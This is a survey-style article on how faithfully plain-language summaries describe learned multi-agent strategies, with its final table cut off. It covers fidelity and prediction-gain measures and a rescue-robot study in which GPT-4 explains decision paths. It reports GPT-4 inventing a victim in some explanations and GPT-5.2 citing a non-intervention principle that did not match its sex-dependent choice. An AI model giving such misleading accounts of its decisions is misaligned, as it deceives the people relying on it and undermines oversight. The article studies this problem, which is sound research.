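# Faithfulness of Simplified Explanations of Learned Multi-Agent Strategies

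## Learned team strategies, their summaries and what faithful means

A simplified explanation of a learned multi-agent strategy is a short account of what several trained agents do when they act together or against each other, usually in a few sentences of ordinary language. For example, "They punish whoever cuts the price" could describe a group of pricing programs, and "They put out the fires before they carry anyone out" might describe a team of rescue robots. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the agents it describes. This is hard to check because the strategy is stored in a neural network or a large table of numbers produced by training, and nobody wrote it down in words first. The people who depend on the explanation, such as a rescue operator or a competition authority, usually cannot read the network themselves.

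### Agents, policies and teams

In this field, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its situation and picks an action. Most of the strategies discussed here come from reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The result is a policy, also called a strategy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and the agent draws one accordingly.

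Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such learners into one environment, where the actions that earn one learner reward depend on what the others do. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers the case in which all agents share a single reward. In that paper, a local policy is the rule one agent uses to choose actions based on what it has itself seen and done so far, and the joint policy is the set of all the agents' local policies.

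Under centralised control, one controller receives every agent's observations and picks all their actions at once. This makes coordination easy, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Under decentralised control, each agent acts only on its own observations. Amato describes a mixture of the two as the most common arrangement. Designers train the agents with information that no single agent will have later, such as the true state of the world or the other agents' policies, and then let each agent act on its own observations. Designers can also train every agent separately from the start, which needs the fewest assumptions.

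Decentralised teams are harder to describe than centralised ones. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a search-and-rescue mission in which a human operator has to work alongside several robots. Each robot follows its own policy and may not know what the others are doing. The robots also share no clock, so the operator cannot tell which task came first just by reading their separate logs.

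### A summary of a policy and an explanation of one decision

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain a whole policy, one sequence of play, or a single action in a given situation. A plain-language summary explains the whole policy, which is usually called a "global" explanation. A "local" explanation covers a single decision, such as why robot 2 turned back at a particular corridor at a particular moment.

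A summary of a strategy can be wrong about many more situations than an explanation of a single action. "Robot 2 turned back because the corridor was on fire" is right or wrong about one moment, while "The robots avoid fire" covers every situation the robots may ever meet, including those that no log contains.

Researchers have been trying to generate such summaries automatically for about a decade. Hayes and Shah generated descriptions of robot controllers in 2017, and *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that their tests included a multi-agent setting and compared the generated descriptions with experts' descriptions. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used a language model to summarise an agent's behaviour. People rated its summaries above those of HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method, but the difference in how well they identified the correct agent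 using each method's summaries was not statistically significant. Other researchers train a surrogate, a simpler model such as a small decision tree, to imitate the policy, and then interpret the surrogate instead.

### Faithful, plausible, and two ways of being faithful

People can like an explanation that tells them little about the agent. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay on language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrives at its output. Most later work uses this distinction. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a prisoner will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the program's reasons.

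They therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise the true account would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to tests of usefulness, using the example of an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it because they learn that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

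Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it will be wrong on some input, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. They want evaluations to report how faithful an explanation is, on which tasks, and for which region of inputs. This seems the only workable standard for a few sentences about a team of neural networks, and it means that faithfulness has to be measured.

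Before measuring faithfulness, one has to decide whether an account should match what the agents do (behavioural faithfulness) or what makes them do it (mechanistic faithfulness). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) works through this distinction for a self-driving model that controls a single vehicle, not a team, and writes down its reasoning before it steers. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The model writes that the neighbouring lane is clear and that the broken centre line permits crossing, and then changes lanes. The text agrees with the manoeuvre, but finding out whether the stated reasons produced it requires an intervention, which means forcing a change and watching what follows. If the tree is edited out of the image, the car should drive straight on. If the tester overwrites the model's written decision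 "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right. If it keeps its lane anyway, the text accompanied the computation that steered the car but did not control it.

Foutter and colleagues prove that, given perfect judges of consistency, a mechanistically faithful model will pass every check of agreement between scene, text and action. A model that passes every check may still be unfaithful, because it can write consistent text but compute its steering in some other way. They also compared a driving model's outputs on 200 driving scenes before and after further training with reinforcement learning. The predicted path often improved where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, which suggests that the two are only loosely coupled.

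### Fidelity depends on where one looks

The standard measure of behavioural faithfulness is fidelity, the share of situations in which the simplified account predicts the action that the policy takes. Write π(s) for the agent's action in situation s, and π̂(s) for the action that the account leads one to expect. Let μ(s) be the weight of situation s in the test, with all the weights adding up to one. Then

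$$F_\mu=\sum_s \mu(s)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

where the bold 1 counts one for a match and zero for a miss. This is the expected agreement over the distribution μ. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, a study of surrogates for single game-playing agents, use the simplest version, a plain average over a set of states. For a team, π(s) can stand for one agent's action or for the whole combination, and the two scores may differ widely.

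The subscript μ is easy to overlook, but fidelity depends on it. Suppose a delivery robot spends 99 percent of its time on open floor and 1 percent at junctions, and an explanation of its behavior is always right on open floor and always wrong at junctions. The explanation's fidelity is 99 percent when weighted by time but zero when measured only at junctions. Both figures are correct, but anyone who wants to know whether two robots will collide needs the junction figure.

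*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how an average score can hide a simple model's poor fit near the point it is meant to explain. Burger trained a neural network to separate two groups of points and chose 50 places where the network was almost undecided. Around each place, he fitted a simple model to imitate the network, then compared the two models' probabilities on fresh points. The mean squared difference was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the chosen place. Only 4.3 percent of the test points fell in that inner region, while 78.3 percent fell in the outermost one, so the average mostly reflected the good agreement far from the chosen place.

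The gap was plainer when Burger compared the simple model with a forecast that always gives the same probability. The simple model's disagreement was 74 percent lower than the forecast's overall, but only 26 percent lower near the target. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a similar drop for a linear imitation of a neural network trained on Californian housing data. The imitation's fidelity score held up on the tenth of homes with the highest incomes but fell to 0.289 on the tenth with the lowest.

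Two results from Qian and colleagues show that high fidelity, meaning frequent agreement with the original policy's actions, can mislead even when it is measured on the states the agent visits. One of their agents, trained to play the maze game *Ms. Pac-Man*, took the same action throughout, so every surrogate matched it, and they rightly discard the case as uninformative. In a moon-landing game, a decision tree agreed with the original policy in 78.0 percent of states and a logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, in 73.0 percent. When each surrogate then flew the lander itself, the tree earned 45.6 percent of the original's score and the regression 198.4 percent. Fidelity counts every mismatch equally, whether it has no effect or crashes the lander. Qian and colleagues conclude that score should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants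 to replace the policy, but not for someone who wants to understand it, because a surrogate that scores nearly twice as much as the original is doing something different, and its success is no evidence of faithfulness.

### Prediction gain

A formula or a tree yields a predicted action mechanically. A sentence does not, so somebody has to read it and work out what the agents will do. Prediction gain measures how much the sentence helps: it is the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus the reader's accuracy without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call it simulatability gain and add a version that allows for how much room for improvement there was:

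$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

A value of 1 means the explanation made readers' predictions perfect, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made their predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested language models' explanations of their own answers, in tasks that involved no teams and no policies unfolding over time. For example, a model received a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. A second model, the predictor, was given the description and the answer, along with a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It predicted the first model's answer for that patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The similar cases were real records from the same dataset, which avoided the medically absurd patients that artificial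 edits tend to create. The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. It used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, and averaged the results over five predictors.

Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 percent. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 percent, a normalised gain of about 35 percent.

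Results varied widely around the averages. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were what the study calls highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly when given the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not intervening, but swerved when the sexes were swapped. Averaged over all models, the normalised gain was 42.8 percent on a diabetes dataset and 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas of this sort, where Gemma 3 12B scored minus 30.4 percent.

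The prediction gain also depends on the predictor and the test questions, not only on the explanation. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from the explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12, because the stronger ones already guessed well without help.

It is also a behavioural measure. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points out of 30 or more. They take this difference, which was consistent across all five families, as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Still, explanations from a model with no access to the original model's workings provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

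### Two robots and two doors

All of this applies to teams too, with complications that an invented example can show. Two robots, A and B, leave a room many times a day through two doors. They always take different doors, and each takes the left one half the time. Someone watches robot A for a month and writes, "It picks a door at random." Someone else watches B and writes the same. The combined summary is "Each picks a door at random."

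The sentence is exact for each robot alone. A reader who applies it to the pair and assumes the two choices are independent will get the last column of this table.

| Robot A | Robot B | Actual share of runs | Share if each chose independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | right | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| right | left | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| left | left | 0 | 1/4 |
| right | right | 0 | 1/4 |

The reader expects a clash in half of all runs, and none ever happens. No amount of further data on A alone or on B alone would expose the mistake, because what the summary leaves out is the dependence between them. (With policies that involve chance, one has to compare frequencies like these. Simple agreement fails here: even a guesser who knows the true odds for robot A names its door correctly only half the time.)

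Prediction gain detects the omission if the observer is asked the right question. An observer who sees which door A has taken, but has no explanation, predicts B's door correctly half the time. The summary "each picks a door at random" does not improve on that, while "they always take different doors" raises accuracy to 100 percent, a normalised gain of 1. If the observer does not see A's choice, neither summary helps predict B's.

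The error grows with the number of robots. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) study the two-door situation as the XOR game and extend it to more players. In the two-player game, agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. With four agents and four actions, 24 of the 256 combinations avoid every clash. The summary "each picks at random" would then predict a clash in about 91 percent of runs for a team that never has one.

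If two robots, A and B, each toss their own coin to choose a door, they cannot be sure of choosing different doors. If A goes left with probability p and B with probability q, they differ with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p), which equals 1 only when one of them always goes left and the other always goes right. Fu and colleagues show that if both follow the same random rule, they succeed at most half the time. For the robots to be random and always differ, their choices must be linked. A could toss a coin while B watches and takes the other door, or both could read a common clock, with A going left on even seconds and B on odd ones. Game theorists call the arrangement with a common signal a correlated equilibrium.

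The watching team and the clock team produce identical records, so the summary "they always take different doors" is behaviourally faithful to both. Forcing A through the left door, regardless of what it would have chosen, reveals the difference between them. The watching B goes right every time, while the clock-reading B follows the clock and runs into A in half the trials. A summary that adds "because B watches A" is therefore mechanistically faithful to the watching team but false of the clock team. With several agents, the mechanism may lie in a signal that passes between them, outside any single network.

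A summary of a team's strategy can also become false when the agents get new partners. When Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each agent, the pair learned to avoid each other by settling on one of two fixed conventions, and which one depended on the random starting point of training. If A comes from a team whose convention is "A left, B right" and B comes from a team with the opposite convention, both will always go left. "The robots avoid each other" is true of each original team but not of the individual robots, since each only follows its half of the convention. In the same study, agents whose choices could depend on a partner's current action did adjust. On a bridge too narrow for two, the first agent sometimes crossed and sometimes waited, and the second acted accordingly. A summary of a team therefore needs to specify which partners it holds for, unless the reader already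 knows.

The last complication is off-path behaviour, meaning what agents would do in situations that their normal play never reaches. Suppose the summary of the two robots continues, "If they ever meet at the same door, B backs off." They never meet in normal play, so a test weighted by normal play gives that situation zero weight, and fidelity would not change even if the claim were wrong. Only a forced meeting can test the claim, and the meeting has to be one that could really occur. Artificial test cases can fail this requirement. When Burger generated them from census records by adding random noise to five numerical entries, about 73 percent were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. He recommends stating whether an explanation concerns plausible inputs or hypothetical ones.

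A threat concerns what agents would do in a situation that may never arise. If a group of pricing programs keeps prices high and none ever undercuts the others, the sales record fits "they would punish any program that cut its price" and "they would let a price cut pass" equally well.

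## A rescue team explained by a language model

An engineer robot that moves east may be going to explore a new room or to clear rubble, and the move alone doesn't show which. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had language models explain such moves and checked whether the explanations identified the strategy the robots were actually following.

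The two robots, a medic and an engineer, work in a simulated disaster site of 20 rooms. The medic can rescue victims and the engineer can remove rubble. Rubble may hide a victim, so some rescues need both robots. Each robot sees only the room it is in, but the two share everything they have seen. At every step, a robot either moves to a neighbouring room or does its job.

Zhang and colleagues wrote three policies for the pair by hand. Under Search, the robots explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue anyone. Under Rescue, they clear rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them. Under Fixed, they ignore both and move in a set pattern. These agents learned nothing, but the researchers knew the strategy and goal behind each move and could check the explanations against them.

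### Imitating the robots with a tree

The first step is to train a decision tree to imitate each robot. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether room (3, 4) contains rubble, and each answer leads either to another question or to an action.

The obvious way to train one is to record the robot at work and fit the tree to the recordings. The trouble starts with the tree's first mistake. Suppose it sends the medic into a corner that the real medic never visits. The recordings contain no advice for that corner, so the tree is likely to go wrong again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, designed the algorithm DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to deal with this. Applied to a tree, it works as follows:

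1. Run the original policy and record each situation with the action taken.
2. Train a tree on the records.
3. Let the tree control the robot, and note the situations it gets into.
4. Ask the original policy what it would have done in each of them, and add the answers to the records.
5. Train a new tree on all the records and return to step 3. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in a final check.

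The gain from DAgger can be large. If an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the original policy meets, it can make up to T²ε mistakes in a run of T steps, because one error leads to others. If ε is instead its error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, which is the rate DAgger trains it to reduce, the expected number is Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes in the first case and an expected 0.1 in the second.

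The method also needs more access than the 2025 paper suggests in describing it as based only on observed states and actions. DAgger requires someone to put the policy into chosen situations and see what it does, which is impossible with only the log of a finished mission. An earlier version, described in *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), did fit the tree to recorded runs alone.

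Over 5,000 simulated runs, the trees matched the medic's actions in 88 percent of cases under Search and 87 percent under Rescue, and the engineer's in 83 and 96 percent. Both trees matched the Fixed pattern perfectly. Agreement was lower in two single-agent games, at 78 percent in *Pac-Man* and 75 percent in a small navigation task.

### Earlier trees, for one agent and for teams

Researchers had extracted trees from policies before, mostly for other purposes. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, wanted policies that a computer could check for safety. Their algorithm, VIPER, refines DAgger by giving more weight to situations in which a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. Its trees for single agents were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. The checking program found a case in which one of these trees lost a simplified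 game of Pong, but with a slightly longer paddle the tree provably never loses. They also constructed a problem in which an imitator that agrees with the original policy almost everywhere scores nothing, while another that disagrees much of the time gets nearly the full score.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to teams in two ways. IVIPER grows a tree for each agent separately. MAVIPER grows the trees together, predicting at each stage what the teammates' finished trees will do. In one test game, two defenders must cover two targets, and only they know which is real. The separately grown trees both used mainly information about the real target, which left the other uncovered and made it easier for the intruder to guess which was real. The jointly grown trees divided the targets between them. Against a range of opponents, the separate trees succeeded in 33 percent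 of games and the joint ones in 77 percent. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) later matched the performance of joint training in a fraction of the computing time.

These studies measured how well the trees played and did not test whether reading them helped anyone understand the agents. The failure of the separate trees still matters for explanation because, as in the two-door problem, trees that each do well alone can miss how the agents divide the work. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy separately for the medic and the engineer, but they don't report how often the trees were right about both robots at once.

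### From the tree to a sentence

The second step follows the tree from its first question to the chosen action and lists the answers along the way. This list, called the decision path, can be long. In one worked example, 32 statements lead to the engineer's move east into room (1, 2). They include "room (3, 4) contains rubble", "room (0, 3) has been explored" and "medic is not in room (2, 4)", so the path can at least record that one robot's choice depends on the other's location.

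In the third step, a language model receives the path, the action, a description of the site, a note on how to read the path, and three worked examples by a human expert. The model is not trained further. The expert explains the 32 statements in two sentences, writing that the engineer moves east because room (2, 2) contains rubble and that it seems to be looking mainly for rubble to remove. The expert leaves out the rubble in room (3, 4), which is also on the path.

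The program writes an explanation only if the tree and the robot choose the same action. This avoids explaining a move that the robot did not make, but it would leave about one in six of the engineer's decisions under Search unexplained. The tree and the robot may also choose the same action for different reasons, just as the watching team and the clock team in the two-door example left identical records for different reasons.

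Omissions from the path are just as hard to interpret. In a sample conversation from the earlier 2023 version, a user asks why the medic did not consider a victim in room (2, 2). The language model answers that either the observation left out the victim or the medic did not take it into account. The medic may also have taken the victim into account, and the tree reproduced the move without needing to check for that victim. Zhang and colleagues wrote only that the agent "may" have used the rules on the path.

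### One move that fits two strategies

Zhang and colleagues compared three inputs to the language model to find out what the tree contributes. One contained the decision path, another a sample of other situations with the robot's actions in them, and the third only the current situation and action. The most informative cases were ambiguous states, in which the current move fits both Search and Rescue but the next move will differ between the two. A human expert marked 20 explanations by GPT-4 for each combination of policy and input, half about the medic and half about the engineer. GPT-4 then predicted the robot's next action from its own explanation.

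| Actual policy | Input to GPT-4 | Strategy named correctly | Exact goal named correctly | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Decision path | 90% | 35% | 90% |
| Search | Sampled actions | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Search | Current move only | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Rescue | Decision path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Rescue | Sampled actions | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Rescue | Current move only | 70% | 75% | 80% |

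Without the path, GPT-4 never identified the Search policy in these states. It defaulted to describing a team that clears rubble and saves people whenever it can, although one of the expert's worked examples in every prompt came from a team that searched first. The same default explains why GPT-4 correctly named the Rescue strategy in 70 percent of cases with no information about how the robots usually behave. A test that used only the Rescue robots would have made such explanations look fairly faithful.

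The path works because its questions differ between Search, where most are about which rooms the robots have explored, and Rescue, where they are about rubble. People seem to need the same help. In *Understanding Your Agent*, a second paper from 2023, Zhang, Guo and colleagues let ten participants question the language model about its explanations. The participants often assumed that the robots would clear and rescue at once, and found the conversation useful mainly when the robots searched first.

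The 90 percent is a rough figure because it comes from only 20 cases, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 68 to 99 percent. The interval for zero out of 20 stops at 17 percent, so chance cannot explain the gap. The input format may explain some of it. GPT-4 received the path in plain sentences and the other inputs as rows of ones and zeros, because describing a single situation fully in words would have taken about 1,200 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) instead of 440.

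Naming the strategy is also easier than naming the goal. In the ambiguous Search states, explanations based on the path identified the exact room the robot was heading for in only 35 percent of cases. When a Search robot was one step from its goal, they identified the goal in 70 percent of cases, compared with 95 and 90 percent for the two alternatives. The paper's claim that the path did worse only on long-term goals under Rescue leaves out this exception.

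Explanations that included the path also mostly ranked higher in a larger automatic test. GPT-4o was given the true facts and ranked explanations of 100 decisions in each setting. For GPT-4's explanations of the Rescue robots, it ranked the version with the path first for correctness in 50 percent of cases, compared with 29 and 21 percent for the other two versions. In *Pac-Man*, however, it most often ranked the version based on the current move alone first.

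### When the path runs out

The method failed at one kind of prediction. When a Rescue robot was about to complete its current task, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 8 of 20 cases (40 percent) using the path, compared with 15 (75 percent) using sampled actions and 13 (65 percent) using only the current move. With so few cases, chance may account for part of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues convincingly attribute the failure to the path containing only the questions that led to the present action. Once the engineer has cleared a heap of rubble, its next move depends on questions elsewhere in the tree. They suggest adding a description of the current situation to the prompt. The failure did not extend to Search, where accuracy at the same point was 80 percent with the path and at most 50 percent without it.

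The Fixed robots produced the opposite mismatch. When given the path, GPT-4 identified in 80 percent of cases that the robots were following a set pattern, but predicted their next action in only 40 percent. When given sampled actions, it predicted the next action in 65 percent of cases and identified the strategy in 5 percent. Prediction scores alone would therefore favour the sampled actions, even though they were the worse explanation. The samples showed robots going north and south, and a robot in the northernmost row cannot go further north, so GPT-4 could often predict the move without identifying the strategy.

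### What the students understood and what they liked

Next, 29 participants, described in the paper as university students, watched animations of the robots and predicted the next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanations came from four sources: GPT-4 with the decision path, GPT-4 with sampled actions, a fixed template that turned the path into sentences, and a human expert.

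Participants predicted best with the path-based explanations or the expert's. The paper reports the advantage of the path-based explanations as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio divides the odds under one condition by the odds under another. In the appendix, the ratio is 14.15 compared with no explanation, 18.14 compared with sampled actions and 4.01 compared with the template. The main text matches the same numbers to different conditions, with 14.15 for sampled actions, 18.14 for the template and 4.01 for no explanation.

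The appendix's labelling is probably right, because the condition without an explanation had by far the most answers and 14.15 is the estimate with the smallest standard error. If so, and if half the participants had been right without help, about 93 percent would have been right with the path-based explanation. All three advantages are statistically significant, so the path-based explanation did better whichever labelling is correct. The size of each advantage is very uncertain, since the standard errors imply 95 percent intervals of about 6 to 33, 5 to 61 and 1.5 to 11.

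The study found no significant difference in prediction accuracy between the path-based explanations and the expert's. This is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the comparison depends on only 16 pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a ten-to-six split of those pairs.

The participants' preferences did not match their performance. They preferred the path-based explanations to the template ones, and the expert's to both. But they showed no significant preference between explanations based on the path and those based on sampled actions, even though they predicted much worse with sampled actions. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation did not fit the robot's strategy but had liked it as much or more anyway, because it could have been true of another policy. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning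 about plausible explanations applies here.

Preferences also changed from one study to the next. In an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, from 2023, 40 people compared explanations. They did prefer the path explanations to the sampled-action ones, and they did not prefer the expert's.

### Hallucinations that readers miss

GPT-4's explanations sometimes contained hallucinations, such as a claim that the medic was going to rescue a victim whom it then walked past. In the 2023 results, hallucinations appeared in 0 to 15 percent of explanations when GPT-4 was given the path, and in 12 to 60 percent when it was given only the current move. For the Fixed robots, GPT-4 hallucinated more often with sampled actions (57 percent) than with only the current move (30 percent), even though it had more information, apparently because it made more cautious claims when it had less.

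In the 2025 study, participants saw an example of a false explanation during the tutorial and were asked to flag any others they found. Their flags were not significantly associated with the actual hallucinations (odds ratio 1.62, p = 0.61). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. The test alone is too imprecise to establish that, because the 95 percent interval of roughly 0.3 to 10 is also consistent with readers detecting them fairly well.

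Earlier results support the conclusion that a rescue service should not count on its operators to catch false explanations. In the 2023 comparison, about half of the explanations based on sampled actions contained a hallucination, and participants liked these as much as the others. In 2025, actual hallucinations made the path-based explanations less appealing only in the comparison with the template, which never contained any. Participants made worse predictions when they suspected a hallucination in the comparison between the path and the expert, but actual hallucinations had no measurable effect on prediction in any comparison.

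The researchers found no significant correlation between hallucinations in the explanations and the accuracy of predictions based on them, either for GPT-4 or, for the most part, for people. For example, the path-based explanations for Rescue robots that were about to finish a task contained no hallucinations, yet GPT-4's predictions from them were right only 40 percent of the time. Every statement in an explanation can be true but irrelevant to the robot's next move. An explanation that mentions a nonexistent victim in a far corner may still help the reader predict that move correctly.

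The samples are too small to rule out a connection. Even without one, a false statement can do harm that a test of the next move does not measure. For example, the operator might send an ambulance crew to the invented victim.

### How the errors add up

A reader of these explanations is two approximations away from the robot. The tree imitates the policy, and the reader forms an expectation from words about the tree. If the tree disagrees with the policy in a share ε₁ of situations, and the reader disagrees with the tree in a share ε₂ of the same situations, then

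$$\text{agreement of reader and policy}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$$

If the tree matches the policy in 95 of 100 situations and the reader matches the tree in 85, these figures guarantee only that the reader matches the policy in at least 80. In the worst case, the tree's 5 errors and the reader's 15 fall in different situations, so the reader is wrong about the policy 20 times. In the best case, the tree's errors all fall among the reader's 15, and each time the reader's wrong prediction of the tree happens to be what the robot does. The reader then matches the policy in 90 situations.

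The trees in the rescue study were mostly less accurate than this. A reader who misreads a tree 15 percent of the time would be guaranteed to predict the engineer under Search correctly in only 68 percent of cases. The guarantee is lower for the team, because an error about either robot makes the prediction of their joint action wrong. The two Search trees disagree with their robots in 12.3 and 17.1 percent of cases, so both trees are guaranteed to be right together in only about 71 percent, assuming the two figures refer to the same moments. If the reader also misreads each tree 15 percent of the time, the guarantee for the pair falls to 41 percent. Actual agreement would probably be higher, but these averages alone cannot show it.

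The sum works only if every figure covers the same situations, and these figures do not. The tree's accuracy was measured over thousands of random runs, while GPT-4's was measured on sets of 20 situations selected by type. Explaining only the decisions where the tree and the robot agree removes the tree's error for the current move, but the reader has to predict the next move, where the tree may still differ from the robot.

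### Faithful enough to be useful

Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have recovered the robots' real decision process. They write that "an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be *useful*", and compare their explanations to the rough ideas people form about each other or about pets. That may be enough for an operator who wants to know which room the engineer will enter next, but it would not be enough for an investigator who has to find out why the engineer drove past a trapped person, since the answer depends on what information the robot's policy used.

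Because the policies were hand-written, explanations could be marked on whether they named the strategy that the agents actually followed. This strengthens the results, since most studies of trained agents cannot make that check. But using hand-written policies also narrows the results, because a network trained by reinforcement learning may have no strategy that a phrase like "search first" describes, and then there would be nothing to mark the explanation against.

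The method also needs a task that the language model already knows something about and inputs that can be listed as separate facts, which excludes camera images. The hand-marked results for GPT-4 date from 2023, and newer models might well infer the Search strategy from sampled actions alone.

Each explanation also concerns only a single decision by one robot. The test questions were about where that robot was going and why, never about what the medic would do if the engineer turned back.

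## Task summaries for robot teams with a proof of correctness

An operator working alongside a team of robots needs to know which jobs the robots do together and in what order. Explanations of one robot's next move don't provide this information. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) summarised the whole team's behaviour in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, but only for teams under one central controller. In 2026 they extended the work to teams in which each robot follows its own policy, and proved that their summaries are correct and complete under a precise definition. Their robots learn their policies by reinforcement learning, unlike the medic and engineer, whose policies were written by hand.

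### One controller, one likely sequence

The 2022 method starts from recorded runs of a trained team. A user picks yes-or-no features, such as "robot 1 has detected the victim", and the program treats all situations with the same feature values as one abstract state. It counts how often the team moves from one abstract state to another, then looks for the most probable route from the start of the mission to the end. The probability of a route is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the program gives each step with probability p a length of −log p and finds the shortest route.

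In an example with one flying robot and two ground robots, this reduces 63 abstract states and 577 transitions to a chart with three columns. The flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove an obstacle, and the flying robot fights the fire.

In a study with 116 people, participants answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with these charts and 0.9 with animations of the same sequence. They rated the charts significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

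The program also answers questions such as "When does the flying robot rescue the victim?" An earlier single-agent method, adapted to teams, gave the answer that it does so when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and a ground robot does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the answer omits the helper that the rescue requires. Boggess and colleagues restricted the method to relevant robots and features, and participants then answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly, up from 2.3. But the restriction depends on rules that a person supplies, such as that a rescue takes one flying and one ground robot. When the new answer mentions the helper, that detail therefore comes partly from the supplied rules rather than only from the policy.

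### Asking about a different plan

The chart shows one sequence, but the user may prefer another. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a program that lets the user propose one. In the paper's example, the user wants robots I and II to remove the obstacle first, robot I to rescue the victim alone, and robots II and III to fight the fire last. The program translates the plan into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before what, and searches the abstract states for a route that fits. If it finds none, it runs the team again from the states that got furthest through the plan (10 extra runs of up to 50 steps in the experiments) and repeats the search. If that fails too, it explains the first failure, repairs it with the smallest possible change to the plan, and continues until the plan works. In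 the example, the user learns that the fire has to be out before the robots can remove the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim.

An appendix to the 2023 paper offers a proof that a "yes" is always right, on the grounds that at least one recorded decision lies behind every step of the matching route, so the team must be able to carry out the whole route. That doesn't follow, because the steps may come from different runs. Suppose the team sometimes puts out the fire, removes the obstacle and gets stuck, and at other times removes the obstacle, puts out the fire and rescues the victim. If the same robots did both jobs each time, the abstract state afterwards is the same. The program would therefore find the route "fire, obstacle, victim", which this team never completes. The most probable route in the 2022 charts has the same weakness. A "no" is also uncertain,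 because further runs might turn up a match. The 2023 paper claims only that a "no" holds "with high probability" after enough sampling, and gives no figure.

In the accompanying study, 88 people saw the team's plan, a rejected plan and an explanation of the rejection, and judged whether a third plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly with the paper's explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. Random guessing among the three options (yes, no, not sure) would have scored 1.3. The single-agent method explained only the first failure in a plan, and in the paper's sample question the answer depended on the second. Much of the gap may therefore be due to whether the explanation contained the necessary fact at all.

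### Building a chart from separate logs

In a decentralised team, each robot's log lists only the tasks it took part in, and no shared clock aligns the logs. In the 2026 paper, Boggess and colleagues combine the logs into a Hasse diagram, a chart in which an arrow from one task to another means the first came earlier. Each task appears once, with the robots that did it. If no path of arrows connects two tasks, their order cannot be determined from the logs.

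Suppose three robots have four tasks and return these logs:

| Robot | Tasks in order |
|---|---|
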